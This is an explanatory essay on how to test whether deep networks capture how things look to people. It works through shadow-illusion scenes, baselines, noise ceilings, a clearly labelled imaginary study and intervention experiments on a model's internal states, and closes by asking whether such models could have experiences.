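In another commentary, Koculak and Wierzchoń argue that researchers who model human vision should take conscious experience into account. People can sometimes categorise an object correctly while denying that they saw it, and a brain area that responds to faces can become active when someone reports seeing nothing. Correct answers and brain activity are therefore not enough to show that someone saw the object.

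Koculak and Wierzchoń propose "context dependence" as a rough, measurable stand-in for subjective experience in deep networks. A system is context dependent if other parts of the scene, or earlier events, alter how it processes a stimulus. They choose this measure because conscious vision seems to be what joins distant parts of a scene into a coherent whole. If a network were susceptible to the same illusions as people, or categorised an object differently because of the objects around it, they would count this as a strong argument that it is functionally similar to human vision.

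The proposal suits cases like the checker shadow and the motion aftereffect. But context dependence alone is not enough, because even a camera with automatic exposure records the same wall as darker when a bright lamp comes into the frame. The network would have to depend on context in the same ways people do. Even then, the link with experience is weak, because Koculak and Wierzchoń accept that some context effects, including illusions like the Kanizsa triangle, can happen without consciousness. Their measure is more useful for testing whether a model captures how things appear to people than whether it has any experiences.

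### Six requirements

A convincing study has to exclude several explanations of how a model could do well without modelling appearance:

1. The stimuli must be new, or the model could recall the answer. Some scenes should also break the textbook rule that the square in the shadow looks lighter, for example by giving that square such dark paint that it looks darker.
2. Appearance and physical fact must diverge, or an accurate measuring device would pass. In a shadow scene, the experimenter has to separate appearance from two physical facts, the light that comes from the square and the paint on it.
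3. The model must predict amounts, or it could get by on lucky or lopsided answers to questions with two options. In their commentary, Li and Mur also recommend continuous measures over yes-or-no answers. Neri reports that some networks looked human-like on coarse measures of behaviour but differed glaringly from people on finer ones.
4. The model must beat simple baselines, or something much simpler could explain its success. For colour similarity, one baseline is a standard colour-difference formula such as CIEDE2000. Another is an untrained network of the same design. One research group concluded that human-like colour categories emerge when a network learns to recognise objects, but Bowers and colleagues point out that the group's untrained network showed some of the effect too. A simple baseline can also capture things that a complex model misses. Jozwik (2023) found that features anyone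 could name, such as "eye" and "wheel", accounted for some human brain activity that deep networks did not.
5. The model must predict individuals, or it could succeed by giving an average answer that fits nobody. Chandran and colleagues, in another commentary, suggest training and testing a network on the same person's judgements.
6. Changing the model's internal state must change its report of appearance but not its report of the physical facts. Otherwise the state could be like the second unit in the tiny network, which an experimenter can decode but the network ignores.

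### A worked example

The following study and its numbers are imaginary. Participants see new computer-rendered scenes, each with a chequered board, a shadow and a marked square. They adjust a grey patch on a plain background until as much light seems to come from the patch as from the square, so they are matching brightness, not the shade of the surface. A model that hasn't been trained on matches for these scenes gets the same pictures and predicts the average setting.

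Each scene also needs rival predictions. One is the light that the square actually sends. Another is the light that its paint would send outside the shadow, where 100 units fall on the board. Paint that reflects 50% would give a prediction of 50. A third comes from a contrast formula, which raises the predicted setting when the neighbouring squares are dark but does not account for shadows. CIEDE2000 could not replace this formula, because it gives a difference of zero for two greys that send the same light, so its prediction would be the same as the first.

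| Scene | Light | Paint | Contrast formula | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-edged shadow | 20 | 50 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| Deeper shadow | 12 | 60 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| Fainter shadow | 40 | 50 | 43 | 47 | 46 |
| First scene with a sharp-edged shadow | 20 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| **Average error** | 11 | 18.5 | 4.75 | 1.75 | |

A real study would need many more scenes, but these four show the reasoning. People's settings lie between the light and the paint, so a model that measured either one perfectly would predict them badly. The model's average error of 1.75 is much smaller than the contrast formula's 4.75.

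The noise ceiling limits how small the error could be. Suppose a second group of the same size does the task, and its mean settings differ from the first group's by 1.4 on average. Both groups' means contain noise, so a model that had the true values would still differ from either group's means by about 1.4 / √2 ≈ 1. The best possible improvement on the contrast formula is therefore 4.75 − 1 = 3.75, and the model's improvement of 3 is 80% of that.

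The last scene distinguishes the model from the contrast formula more clearly than the averages do. It differs from the first scene only in the edge of the shadow, which looks more like a change of paint when it is sharp. This difference lowers people's setting by 9 and the model's by 6, so the model captures about two-thirds of the effect. The formula's prediction stays the same. Although its predictions correlate with people's settings at 0.82, the formula evidently lacks something that affects how the square looks to people.

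The experimenter then tests predictions for individuals. In the first scene, one participant chose 40 and another chose 28, so a prediction of 34 is wrong by 6 for each. The model now gets ten of each person's settings from other scenes. It again has to beat a simple baseline, which adds the person's usual deviation to the group average. If the first participant's other settings were typically 5 above the group's average, this baseline predicts 39, an error of 1. To do better across many scenes, the model would have to learn something more specific, such as her unusual sensitivity to soft edges.

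### Changing the state and asking again

So far, the experimenter has tested only the model's answers. To test whether the model uses an internal state that represents appearance, she can make use of the two scenes that differ only in the edge of the shadow:

1. Ask the model two questions about the soft-edged scene: what setting people would choose, and how much light the square really sends. It answers 33 and 20.
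2. Ask the same questions about the sharp-edged scene. It answers 27 and 20.
3. Find a part of the model's internal state that differs between the two scenes.
4. Show the model the soft-edged scene again, but replace that part with its value from the sharp-edged scene.
5. Ask both questions again.
6. As a control, repeat the replacement with a randomly chosen part of the same size.

Taking the replacement from a real scene keeps the state close to ones that the model normally enters. The answers could come out in several ways:

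| Appearance answer | Light answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 20 | The model uses this state for appearance |
| 33 | 20 | The model doesn't use this state for either answer |
| 27 | 14 | The state affects judgements of light in general |
| 33 | 14 | The state concerns the physical light |

If the control changes neither answer, the result in the first row meets the sixth requirement. The third row is harder to interpret, because most people who haven't tried the cardboard would also base their answer about the light on how the square looks. A model that did the same might represent appearance but be unable to ignore it.

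Even the first row is not conclusive. The replaced state might represent only the sharpness of the edge, which is a cause of the appearance, rather than the appearance itself. To check, the experimenter could make the neighbouring squares lighter until the human match falls to the same level. The state should take much the same value in both scenes if it represents appearance, but not if it represents only edge sharpness.

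The state might also encode only the number the model is about to output, 27. In that case, replacing the state would change the predicted setting but not the model's answers to other questions, such as which of two squares looks lighter or how similar the marked square looks to a third one. If the state represents how light the square looks, replacing it should change all of these answers together.

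A successful intervention shows that the model uses a state, but not that the state is organised as people's states are. Bowers and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment in which researchers replaced a network's internal activity with activity derived from human brain scans. The network's accuracy fell from about 80% to less than 10% in one test, but it still recognised objects more often than chance, so the researchers concluded that its representations were similar to the brain's. Bowers and colleagues argue that brain activity related to shape could have driven network states related to texture, so the two might not have represented the same thing.

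The experimenter would therefore also have to compare how the model's states are arranged with how similar people judge the squares to be. The two should match across many squares, and they should match in the part of the state that the intervention showed the model uses.

### What the results would support

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model gives physically correct answers | It reports the right amount of light in new scenes, whether or not the squares look the way they are |
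| The model gives people's answers about appearance | Its predicted settings are close to the noise ceiling, beat the baselines and change as people's do |
| The model's states are organised as human appearances are | The states that it uses for appearance have the same similarity structure as people's judgements |
| The model has experiences itself | None |

A failed intervention would be weak evidence against the third claim, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong part of the model. Outside researchers can't intervene on models whose developers keep the internal states private, so they can test only the first two claims on those models. A successful intervention would not settle whether relations between experiences are all there is to what those experiences are like.

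Testing the fourth claim would require a theory of which systems have experiences, and researchers disagree about that. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) describes the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain, so that a person can talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for any problem. A supporter of this theory might be somewhat interested in an intervention that changed many different answers at once. But *Conscious machines defining questions* argues that such availability is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. The two sides could agree about every number in the imaginary study and still disagree about whether the model experiences the square at all.
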